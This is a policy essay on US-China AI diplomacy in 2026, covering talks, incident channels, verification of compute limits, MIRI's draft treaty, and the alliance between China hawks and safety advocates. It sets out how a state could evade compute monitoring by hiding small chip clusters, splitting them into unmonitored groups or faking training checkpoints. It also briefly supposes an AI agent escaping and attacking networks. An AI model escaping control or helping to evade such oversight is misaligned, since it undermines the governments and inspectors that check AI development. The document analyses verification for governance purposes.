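### Talks, channels, norms and limits

An "agreement with China" can mean four different things. In talks, officials compare their worries and explain what they are doing about them. An incident channel lets one government warn the other quickly, for example that an AI agent has escaped and is attacking networks abroad. A shared norm is a promise about conduct, such as keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. A binding limit forbids something specific, such as training a model with more than a set number of operations.

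Hawks tend to object least to talks with Beijing and most to binding limits, because the United States has more to lose if Beijing breaks a limit. If Beijing lies in talks or fails to send a warning, the United States is roughly where it would have been anyway, but it could lose its lead if Beijing secretly trains a model that both countries had promised not to train.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, but even talks have critics. Semafor's *Debatable: Can the US and China really talk AI?* reports that senators did not divide by party over the idea. Republican James Lankford supported it. Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who has written AI bills with Josh Hawley, was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

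VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who favours strict chip controls, thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. But he also thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that the modest results of the September summit may be nearly all the relationship allows.

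Senior American officials question whether anyone could credibly enforce or verify an agreement on binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026).

### The sceptic's argument

The case against binding limits has four premises:

1. Beijing has broken earlier undertakings.
2. AI work is easy to hide.
3. The United States is an open society, so outsiders would catch it cheating more easily than they would catch China.
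4. Beijing uses talks to win relief from chip controls.

If all four are true, an agreement would restrain the United States but not China, and might also weaken the controls that keep China behind.

The best-known evidence for the first premise is a September 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. In June 2016 the security firm FireEye reported a sharp fall in break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. It may have been partly caused by the American indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014, or by Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces.

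The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was clearly violating the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese men over a long campaign of hacking technology companies, and said the campaign had continued into 2018. Beijing denied the accusations.

This record is a good reason not to rely on a promise alone. It is weaker evidence against an agreement with inspections, because the 2015 pledge had none. Whether hacking violated the pledge also depended on the hacker's purpose, which outsiders can rarely prove. A limit on chips would be easier to check because inspectors can count them.

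The third premise is largely right. If an American company broke a limit, journalists, courts or its own employees might expose it. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret state project could go to prison for espionage. Methods that depend on people talking would therefore catch more American violations than Chinese ones. Monitoring hardware and electricity would be less lopsided, provided China let inspectors in.

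On the fourth premise, hawks seem right about what Beijing wants. In the Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says China needs to "stop this spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team.

Beijing has so far won little relief from US chip controls. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that the United States had taken national security export controls "off the table", according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. But according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested that week that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips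 in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. A hawk could fairly see that as the beginning of a concession.

Beijing has its own suspicions about safety talks. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that the talks could become another way to contain the country's technology, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

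In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner called the hope of a safety treaty fanciful because "breakout" would be too easy. He argued that either country could suddenly abandon the treaty and race to superintelligence, and each would fear that the other was about to. This objection applies regardless of China's record. If he is right, inspectors have to catch a violation before it produces a decisive advantage, and the other country has to be able to respond in time.

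### How inspectors could check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper written mostly by researchers at RAND, divide the problem in two. Inspectors have to confirm that declared chips are doing what their owners claim, and they have to make sure that nobody has a large number of undeclared ones. The main methods would fit together roughly like this:

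1. **Count the chips.** Inspectors could start with the chipmakers' factory records and trace each chip to a data centre. They would then visit the data centre and compare serial numbers.
2. **Measure power and heat.** A busy chip uses more electricity than an idle one. Meters inside a declared site can show roughly how much computing it does, and inspectors can compare that with the work its owner reports. Satellites and electricity records can help to find undeclared sites.
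3. **Read the chips' own records.** Security features inside a chip could make it keep a log of its activity that the owner cannot alter. Inspectors could analyse the log without seeing the model itself.
4. **Watch the traffic between chips.** Thousands of chips training one model constantly exchange data. A device on the cables could check whether the traffic matches the declared work.
5. **Repeat some of the work.** A developer saves copies of a model at stages during training. Inspectors pick some stages at random, run them again on a computer that both countries trust, and see whether they get the same result. If the developer had faked 5 per cent of the stages, 50 random checks would have about a 92 per cent chance of hitting at least one fake.
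6. **Ask people.** Inspectors interview staff, whistleblowers report violations confidentially, and each country's spies look for whatever the other methods have missed.

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks, three technical and three based on people. A state that cheated would then have to defeat several layers at once. But they say that until researchers make substantial progress, a state could probably get around the technical layers, and many of the devices have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

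Logs inside chips would give the clearest view, but relying on them means trusting the chip's maker. China would have reason to suspect a secret flaw in an Nvidia chip, as would the United States in a Huawei chip. Governments might also have to replace older chips that lack the right security features. External devices could work with some existing chips, but a developer might design code and data to fool the repeat test.

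Verification methods that rely on people could start soonest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that they are also more flexible, because an employee can say whether a company is honouring a loosely worded safety commitment, which a power meter cannot measure. However, Baker and colleagues admit that nobody knows how well these methods would work. That depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

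Counting chips may be getting harder. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, The Korea Times reports. Those chips don't appear in Nvidia's sales records, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. If export controls have encouraged China to make its own chips, they may also have made a future agreement harder to verify.

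The two governments already disagree about simpler facts. Washington accuses Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, and Beijing calls the accusations unfounded. According to The Business Times' *The tough AI questions looming over the Trump-Xi summit*, they would have to agree on what counts as improper copying and how to gather evidence of it to settle that dispute. They would have a similar dispute if an inspector found 3,000 unexplained chips.

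### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt, has published the full text of an example treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would set two thresholds:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
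- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need the coalition's approval, and officials would monitor it.

Smaller training runs would need no permission. Anyone whose chips in one place had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to those facilities until engineers developed tamper-resistant controls inside the chips.

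The upper threshold is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model, and some well-known models exceeded it in training. MIRI's researchers estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. The researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

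The coalition would also restrict research towards superintelligence, because better methods could produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing power. It would pressure countries outside the treaty through export controls and sanctions, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. Such disruption would carry the same risks as deterrence by sabotage.

### Hiding 32,000 chips or 320

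An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed of 10^15 operations a second does about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. Dividing the total operations in a training run by that number gives the number of chips needed to finish it in 90 days.

| Training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | $1 billion |
| 10^25 operations | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | $100 million |
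| 10^24 operations | 320 | 0.45 megawatts | $10 million |
| 10^22 operations | 3 | 4 kilowatts | $100,000 |

The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling. The costs use MIRI's 2025 estimate of about $500,000 for 16 H100s.

A cluster of 32,000 chips uses as much electricity as about 37,000 American homes. It needs a large building, a substation and heavy cooling equipment, all of which are visible to satellites. A government that wanted to cheat on an agreement would probably do better to disguise a banned training run as ordinary work in a declared data centre than to build a secret data centre.

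The 320 chips for a run of 10^24 operations fit in 40 servers. They could sit in one room of a university or factory and use no more power than a few hundred homes, so a satellite would have little chance of spotting them. Baker and colleagues cover only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so their methods are meant for runs like the first two in the table. MIRI's limit would require inspectors to find clusters about a tenth of that size.

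A lower limit on computing is also harder to verify inside a declared data centre. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and inspectors can measure its total computing to within 5 per cent. The owner could hide the work of 5,000 chips within that margin, enough for about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. That is less than a sixth of a 10^26 limit but about 16 times a 10^24 limit. About 320 chips could reach the lower limit in the same period, and to notice them the inspectors would need to measure to within about 0.3 per cent.

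A cheater could also use fewer chips for longer. With 1,000 chips, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about eight years, probably too long to be worthwhile, but one of 10^24 operations would take only a month.

Another method is to spread the chips out. MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring, and 20 such groups contain the 320 chips needed for a forbidden run. Linking them over the internet would slow the training down, and buying them all might attract attention, but each group would look legal by itself. A single group of 16 would need nearly five years to reach the threshold for forbidden runs, but it could pass the lower threshold, above which runs need approval, in 18 days. The limit on unmonitored chips therefore does not really enforce the approval rule.

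Even a very good count of chips would miss some. David Krueger thinks governments could find more than 99.9 per cent of existing AI chips. If the world had 20 million chips like the one in the example, the missing 0.1 per cent would be 20,000. A government that had all of these in one place would need nearly five months for a run of 10^26 operations, but could carry out about 60 runs of 10^24 in 90 days.

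A high limit is therefore much easier to verify, but it allows more dangerous models, and their number grows as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. Negotiators could start with a high limit and lower it as verification improved, but they might have to lower it faster than inspectors learned to find small clusters.

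Because methods keep improving, MIRI proposes restricting the research that produces them. This restriction is probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because a researcher may need only a few chips to test a good idea. The proposal would rely largely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect forbidden research, so American violations would again be easier to find than Chinese ones.

The sceptic's second premise is therefore mostly wrong about the largest training runs, though mostly right about small ones. A hawk who accepts this might support limiting training runs to 10^26 operations, with strict inspections. How much a violation would hurt the United States also depends on its lead. If inspectors discovered a forbidden Chinese run after 30 days, the United States would have lost about a month by keeping its promise. It would still be ahead if it had started with a year's lead,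 but if the two countries had been level, China could move in front.

### The costs MIRI admits

Scher and colleagues say their treaty would give up useful AI abilities, cost businesses and investors money, create some openings for authoritarian power and surrender the American lead, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse. Most hawks would probably reject the treaty because it surrenders the lead, though someone who thinks neither country can control a superintelligence may not value that lead much.

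The researchers also admit that inspections could leak secrets, a more serious version of Blumenthal's worry because inspectors from a rival country would have continuous access to American chips. Baker and colleagues want equipment that shows whether a developer has followed a rule but keeps the model, data and code secret. Each government would have to trust that the equipment did only that.

MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their proposal lacks the political support to be adopted soon. They think it could technically prevent the development of superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. If governments wait until they feel sure they need a treaty, it may therefore no longer work.

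Beijing may have some reason of its own to want limits on AI. In September 2026 China's spy chief warned in an article that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the article reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. A party determined to stay in power has no obvious interest in building AI it cannot control, though it might still cheat on an agreement if it thought it could control the result.

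### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Years of unofficial meetings between experts prepared the way for American and Chinese officials to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026). That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites press coverage of the agreement.

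Foreign inspectors could not easily confirm that a country's nuclear forces were keeping to the Lima understanding. They might not need to, because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war and neither would gain much by cheating. That reasoning doesn't apply to limits on AI training, since a country that broke one might gain a great deal.

There were no further official talks on AI safety for two years. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to open a regular dialogue, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would work to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. TechCentral's *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026) reported that he thought Beijing was willing to discuss guardrails because the United States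 was ahead.

In September the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to create an incident channel. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". Both said it would cover risks and benefits. Trump made clear that he did not intend to slow down or share technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

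Through an incident channel, a government can only warn the other about incidents it knows of. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, then agree on which are serious enough to pass on. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might qualify. The United States still has no general federal requirement to report such incidents, only state laws like California's. A hawk who wants prompt warnings from Beijing therefore has a reason to support incident reporting in the United States.

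Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had also not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said a week earlier that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China could improve on testing, since only five of its 10 leading developers published safety test results with any of their releases in the year before the talks.

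Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports.

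The military understanding is broader than the 2024 nuclear one but much vaguer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments also haven't decided which operations count as major, or whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is "involved".

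Trump also said on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He worried that superintelligence "may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Before the September summit, he had wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. His tone has changed, but he did not say what the guardrails would require or when negotiations would start.

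By the end of November, the two governments had agreed to talks, an incident channel and two norms, but not to any binding limit or inspections. Most of the sceptic's argument is about limits, so it gives hawks little reason to oppose what Trump has agreed to and more reason to watch what he offers on chips in return.

### Pressure for a formal agreement

Many Democrats want to go further. Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs led a similar effort in the House, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

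To agree on testing, the United States and China would have to decide whose tests to use. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, and that a Chinese pledge outsiders cannot verify does little to reassure Washington. If the two countries designed and ran the tests together, both might be satisfied, but each would also learn something about the other's models.

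Democrats cannot negotiate with Beijing themselves, and their new majorities do not guarantee that the Senate would approve a treaty. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators voting, so if all 100 voted, the 56 Democrats would need 11 Republicans. Trump could make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but a later president could abandon it just as easily.

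## Whether the alliance is narrow and tactical

Security hawks and safety advocates have spent years defending the same chip controls, but a deal with Beijing could divide them. If China offered to accept inspections and a limit on training runs in exchange for permission to buy Blackwell chips, many safety advocates would be tempted, because the limit would reduce the danger that worries them most. Most security hawks would refuse, because China would have the chips and might cheat on the limit.

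An alliance is narrow if it covers few of the issues its members care about, and tactical if either side would leave once the shared policy stopped serving that side's goal. An alliance can be one without the other. For example, parties in a coalition government may agree on a long programme and abandon each other when the polls change, which makes their alliance broad but tactical.

Almost anyone would drop a policy that had stopped doing any good. An alliance is more than tactical when its members also care about each other's goals, at least enough to make some sacrifice for them.

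### Sharing a policy, a reason or a goal

Judges who disagree about basic principles still have to decide cases together. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argues that they do so through "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they accept the same result and a modest explanation for it without addressing the deeper question. The same happens in politics, where one supporter of protecting endangered species may think people have duties to nature, another may want stable ecosystems, and a third may hope some obscure plant will yield a medicine.

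China hawks and AI safety advocates both support chip controls, partly because both expect Chinese developers to build more capable models if they get the chips. But hawks care most about preserving the American lead, while safety advocates care most about preventing catastrophe.

Sunstein also describes the reverse case, in which people agree on a principle but not on what it requires. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people still disagree about abortion. "America should lead the world in safe AI" is a principle of this kind. Most people in both camps could endorse it, but it does not settle whether to publish a model's weights.

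Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommended incompletely theorized agreements to AI researchers who were divided over whether to work on present harms or distant ones. They warned that such an agreement can be "brittle", because people who have never examined their differences don't know where it will break down. They also warned that settling early on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy.

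The agreement on chips has already broken down in one case, sales to the UAE. The shared reason no longer clearly applies there, and hawks disagree among themselves about whether to sell.

### Positions by faction

Each cell in the table gives one person's or organisation's documented position, which others in the faction may not share. "Unclear" means the public record of the faction's best-known members doesn't settle the matter, though somebody in the faction may well have spoken about it.

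| Dispute | Security hawks | Accelerationists | Populist right | Safety advocates who want regulation | Safety advocates who want a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on China | Moolenaar: for | Sacks: against | Hawley: for a ban on AI trade | Anthropic: for | MIRI: for, to enforce a treaty |
| Slowing AI down | Unclear | Trump: against | Bannon: for a pause | Amodei: for, within the American lead | Krueger: for an indefinite halt |
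| Oversight of large training runs at home | Unclear | Trump: against | Hawley: for federal testing | Anthropic: for California's reporting law | MIRI: for inspections |
| Chip sales to the Gulf | Divided | Sacks: for | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Preempting state safety laws | Unclear | Trump: for | Hawley: against | ARI: against a federal ceiling | Unclear |
| American open-weight models | Moolenaar: for | Trump's Action Plan: for | Hawley: critical of Meta in 2023 | Seger: for, except some highly capable models | MIRI: against training new large ones |
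| A government AGI project | USCC: for in 2024, not repeated since | Unclear | Unclear | Divided | MIRI: against anyone building superintelligence |
| Prohibiting superintelligence | Unclear | Trump: against any slowdown | Bannon: for | Amodei: against a halt, for speed limits | MIRI: for |
| Agreements with Beijing | McGuire: for talks, doubtful of much more | Trump: for talks and norms | Unclear | Amodei: for, but thinks a global pause unlikely | MIRI: for binding limits |

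Security hawks and the regulation wing clearly agree on chips, and to some extent on talking to Beijing. They disagree on open weights. The security hawks' position is unclear on four of the nine rows, and an alliance can hardly cover an issue on which one side has not taken a position. So this alliance is narrow, even if the two sides' views turn out to be compatible on some of those four.

The populist right has more in common with safety advocates than security hawks do. Populists and the halt wing both want to restrict trade in AI with China, slow AI down, test it domestically and prohibit superintelligence, but often for different reasons. Many populists worry about jobs, children and the power of technology companies, and would still worry if superintelligence were proved perfectly controllable. In 2025, Leicht warned safety advocates against empowering populists based on "their current,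 incidental commitments". He also pointed out that members of Congress can propose a bold bill at little risk when nobody expects it to pass, and might behave differently if they had to govern.

### Four records

One way to judge whether the alliance is tactical is to look at what people and organisations in both camps, or working with both, did when beating China and avoiding catastrophe required different things.

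Anthropic has the longest record. Dario Amodei warned four years before co-founding the company that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", according to The Cairo Review. By 2024 he favoured an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from the think tank RAND. Under this strategy, according to Transformer, allied countries would develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then share in AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, or face a militarily superior alliance if they did not.

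In his September 2026 plan, Amodei moved back towards his earlier worry by asking American companies to slow down, but only as far as their lead allowed. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes him as wanting a large lead over autocracies for "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively". When safety and the lead conflict, Amodei gives up some of the lead but not all of it, which is still more than most hawks would give up. His position also suits Anthropic commercially, because its Chinese competitors need the chips, so the company's record cannot show what it would do if chip controls cost it money.

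Matt Pottinger, Amodei's co-author in January 2025, has suffered more politically over chips. He now chairs the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank. When Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the profits, Pottinger told the House Foreign Affairs Committee not to treat the decision as a routine commercial matter, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*. In FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), he said he wanted to dispel myths that were leading policymakers towards "a losing path in our competition with China".

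Pottinger put the competition with China above loyalty to a president he had worked for. But China hawks and AI safety advocates both want to withhold chips from China, so his position on chips doesn't show how he would weigh a Chinese lead in AI against an American AI accident. The article about chips that he signed with Amodei did not commit him to Amodei's later views on slowing down.

Josh Hawley has repeatedly faced the conflict between competing with China and restricting AI at home. He tried to cut AI ties with China in January 2025, and has since proposed mandatory testing, opposed the moratorium on state AI laws and supported a moratorium on data centres. He took these domestic positions even though accelerationists say each one helps Beijing. They have done him little political harm so far, because restricting AI is popular and neither his testing bill nor a national moratorium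 on data centres has become law. His alliance with safety advocates may be strictly tactical. If a safety law suited the largest AI companies, as a licensing system might, he would have to decide whether he cared more about preventing catastrophe or limiting those companies' power.

RAND belongs to both camps. Some of its staff work on export controls, and others wrote most of the working paper on how inspectors could verify an AI agreement with China. Jason Matheny, who became its president in 2022, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Transformer, citing reporting by WIRED, names him among a few officials behind the key work on the October 2022 chip controls. Someone with that background could support chip controls without a bargain between the two camps. As a think tank, RAND can publish research on both denying China chips and making an agreement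 with it, so it does not have to choose between them.

Of the four, Hawley has gone furthest in restricting American companies regardless of what China does, and his main motive is probably not fear of catastrophe. Anthropic has both goals, but it also has a commercial interest in the policy that serves them. The alliance is therefore much more tactical for some members than for others.

### Signs of a deeper overlap

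A spring 2025 article in UnHerd gives a reason to expect hawks and safety advocates to converge. It divides hawks into those who want to accelerate America and those who want to obstruct China, and argues that officials who worry more about advanced AI itself will lean towards obstruction, because beating China is no use if the United States then loses control of what it has built. The most extreme obstructionists would restrain American superintelligence in return for a verifiable agreement, which is close to what MIRI wants.

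Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, made this argument to the hawk-led House China committee, saying that the United States was in two races with China, a familiar one for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage and another towards superintelligence. Someone who accepts that distinction can want to win the first race and fear the second. Leicht noticed that the committee's interest in AGI had revived some safety advocates' hopes of regulating frontier AI on national security grounds.

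The committee's later work on open models is evidence against those hopes. The UnHerd article predicted that obstructionists would keep model weights private because open releases help China. But in November 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee and has done as much as anyone to obstruct China, recommended that the government help American developers publish weights. His recommendations favoured influence over safety where the two required different policies.

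The two camps probably agree most on stopping the theft of models. At an April 2026 House China committee hearing on Chinese acquisition of American AI, Alperovitch (2026), in *China’s Campaign to Steal America’s AI Edge*, said that "we are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher". Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, called China a "fast-following adversary". These are hawkish reasons for security, but the resulting measures would also satisfy a safety advocate, even if they delayed a product. The overlap ends when a developer publishes its model, because anyone can then download it without stealing it.

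Hawks and safety advocates also fear that criminals or terrorists will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In June 2026 the US government acted on the fear of cyberattacks when it used export controls to make Anthropic, an American company, withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, calls the result a "de-facto licensing regime", where officials decide which models the public may use. Some safety advocates have wanted licensing for years, and an administration that opposes AI regulation created a version of it through export controls, which hawks favour.

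That version would satisfy few of them. The government lifted the controls within weeks. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that the government had overstated the added risk of hacking and that the ban did not address the real risk, partly because much commercial software already contains flaws that attackers can exploit. Export law was also a poor fit. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that it deals with the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, whereas customers use a frontier model continuously over the internet. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, doubt that such controls can stop frontier AI from spreading. The episode shows that fear of misuse can lead officials who dislike safety rules to act, but it gives little evidence of whether they would act on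 a warning that a model might escape control.

The third possible overlap is distrust of companies that promise to police themselves, for which hawks have had recent cause. According to a New York Times account that Lau and colleagues summarise, federal agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce Department spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department had also approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now counts as Chinese military companies. Neither had received any by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

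Security hawks who want Congress to write chip rules into law because they don't trust companies to turn down Chinese customers could easily apply the same reasoning to safety testing, since those companies may not turn down a profitable release either. So far, though, most have applied their distrust only to exports. Ted Cruz, who is closer to the accelerationists, has shown how someone can accept the danger and still reject the safety advocates' conclusion. CBS News reported him saying in September 2026 that "if there are gonna be killer robots," he would rather they were American than Chinese.

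### Whether the alliance strengthened the race story

Some critics think safety advocates have paid too much for the hawks' help. Their case goes roughly like this:

1. People and funders worried about catastrophe helped to persuade the Biden administration that AGI was close and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance.
2. The administration therefore made beating China the centre of its AI policy, and chip controls the main means.
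3. Trump kept the race and discarded the safety rules.
4. Beijing now hears talk of AI safety as a plan for containment.

There is evidence for each step. Transformer quotes Axios reporters who found in January 2025 that "every background conversation" with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". Later that month, David Sacks said DeepSeek's newly released R1 model showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order, which in his view had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". In spring 2026, Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the safety advocates' own term to argue for winning, replying that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting another country set the global standard.

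In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo writes that compute governance, the idea of controlling AI by controlling chips, began as a way to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI, but that its supporters turned it mainly against China around 2021 and 2022. He thinks this change has blocked an international safety system, since no such system can work without Chinese companies. Beijing's hostile reaction to Amodei's September plan fits Triolo's account. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that China's government sees calls to slow down as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

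The argument is weakest where it links safety advocates to Trump. American fears of an AI race date from at least 2017, when China published its national AI plan and a sponsored article in The Atlantic by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race. Defense Secretary Mark Esper was warning about China's AI ambitions by 2019, and companies had their own reasons for repeating the story of a race. That story would almost certainly have reached the White House without help from people worried about extinction.

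Safety advocates helped to popularise the idea of a race to AGI, but Trump's advisers Sacks and Sriram Krishnan talk about a race for market share. If the administration had adopted the safety advocates' version, it would have been more reluctant to allow H200 sales to China.

Triolo wrote in mid-2025 that American policy would continue to prevent progress on cooperation. Within eighteen months, the two governments had a dialogue, an incident channel and an understanding about military AI, even though chip controls were still in force. But they have not agreed on any binding limit, and it is impossible to say whether they would have done so without the controls.

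*Export Controls Are AI Safety* defends the alliance by comparing chips to nuclear weapons. In its ranking, the best approach is to stop the weapons from spreading and also cooperate on nuclear power and waste, the second best is only to stop the spread, and the worst is to rely on cooperation alone. The ranking is reasonable if chip controls do stop dangerous AI from spreading. But most countries that gave up nuclear weapons signed a treaty that promised them help with nuclear power in return, and the United States has offered China nothing similar. The essay's proposal, monitored access to American computing power, would be a start, but security hawks are the people most likely to block it.

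So the alliance probably did not create the race story, but it made the story harder for safety advocates to challenge. Anthropic can hardly tell Congress that the race with China is exaggerated while asking for chip controls to stay ahead in it. Hawks who argue for those controls don't face this conflict. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, defends them as a way to preserve America's "technological, economic, and national-security advantages". Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was one of two congressmen who spoke of an "indefinite race", according to the Office of Senator Banks' *U.S. In ‘Indefinite’ AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026). If the race has no definite end, there is no obvious time to use the lead for safety.

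Stix and Maas's warning about conversations cut short suggests another possible drawback. In 2023, safety advocates could have asked the hawks they were helping on chips to support a statute requiring companies to report large training runs. The hawks might have refused, but if they had agreed and Congress had passed the statute, Trump could not have ended the requirement on his first day back in office.
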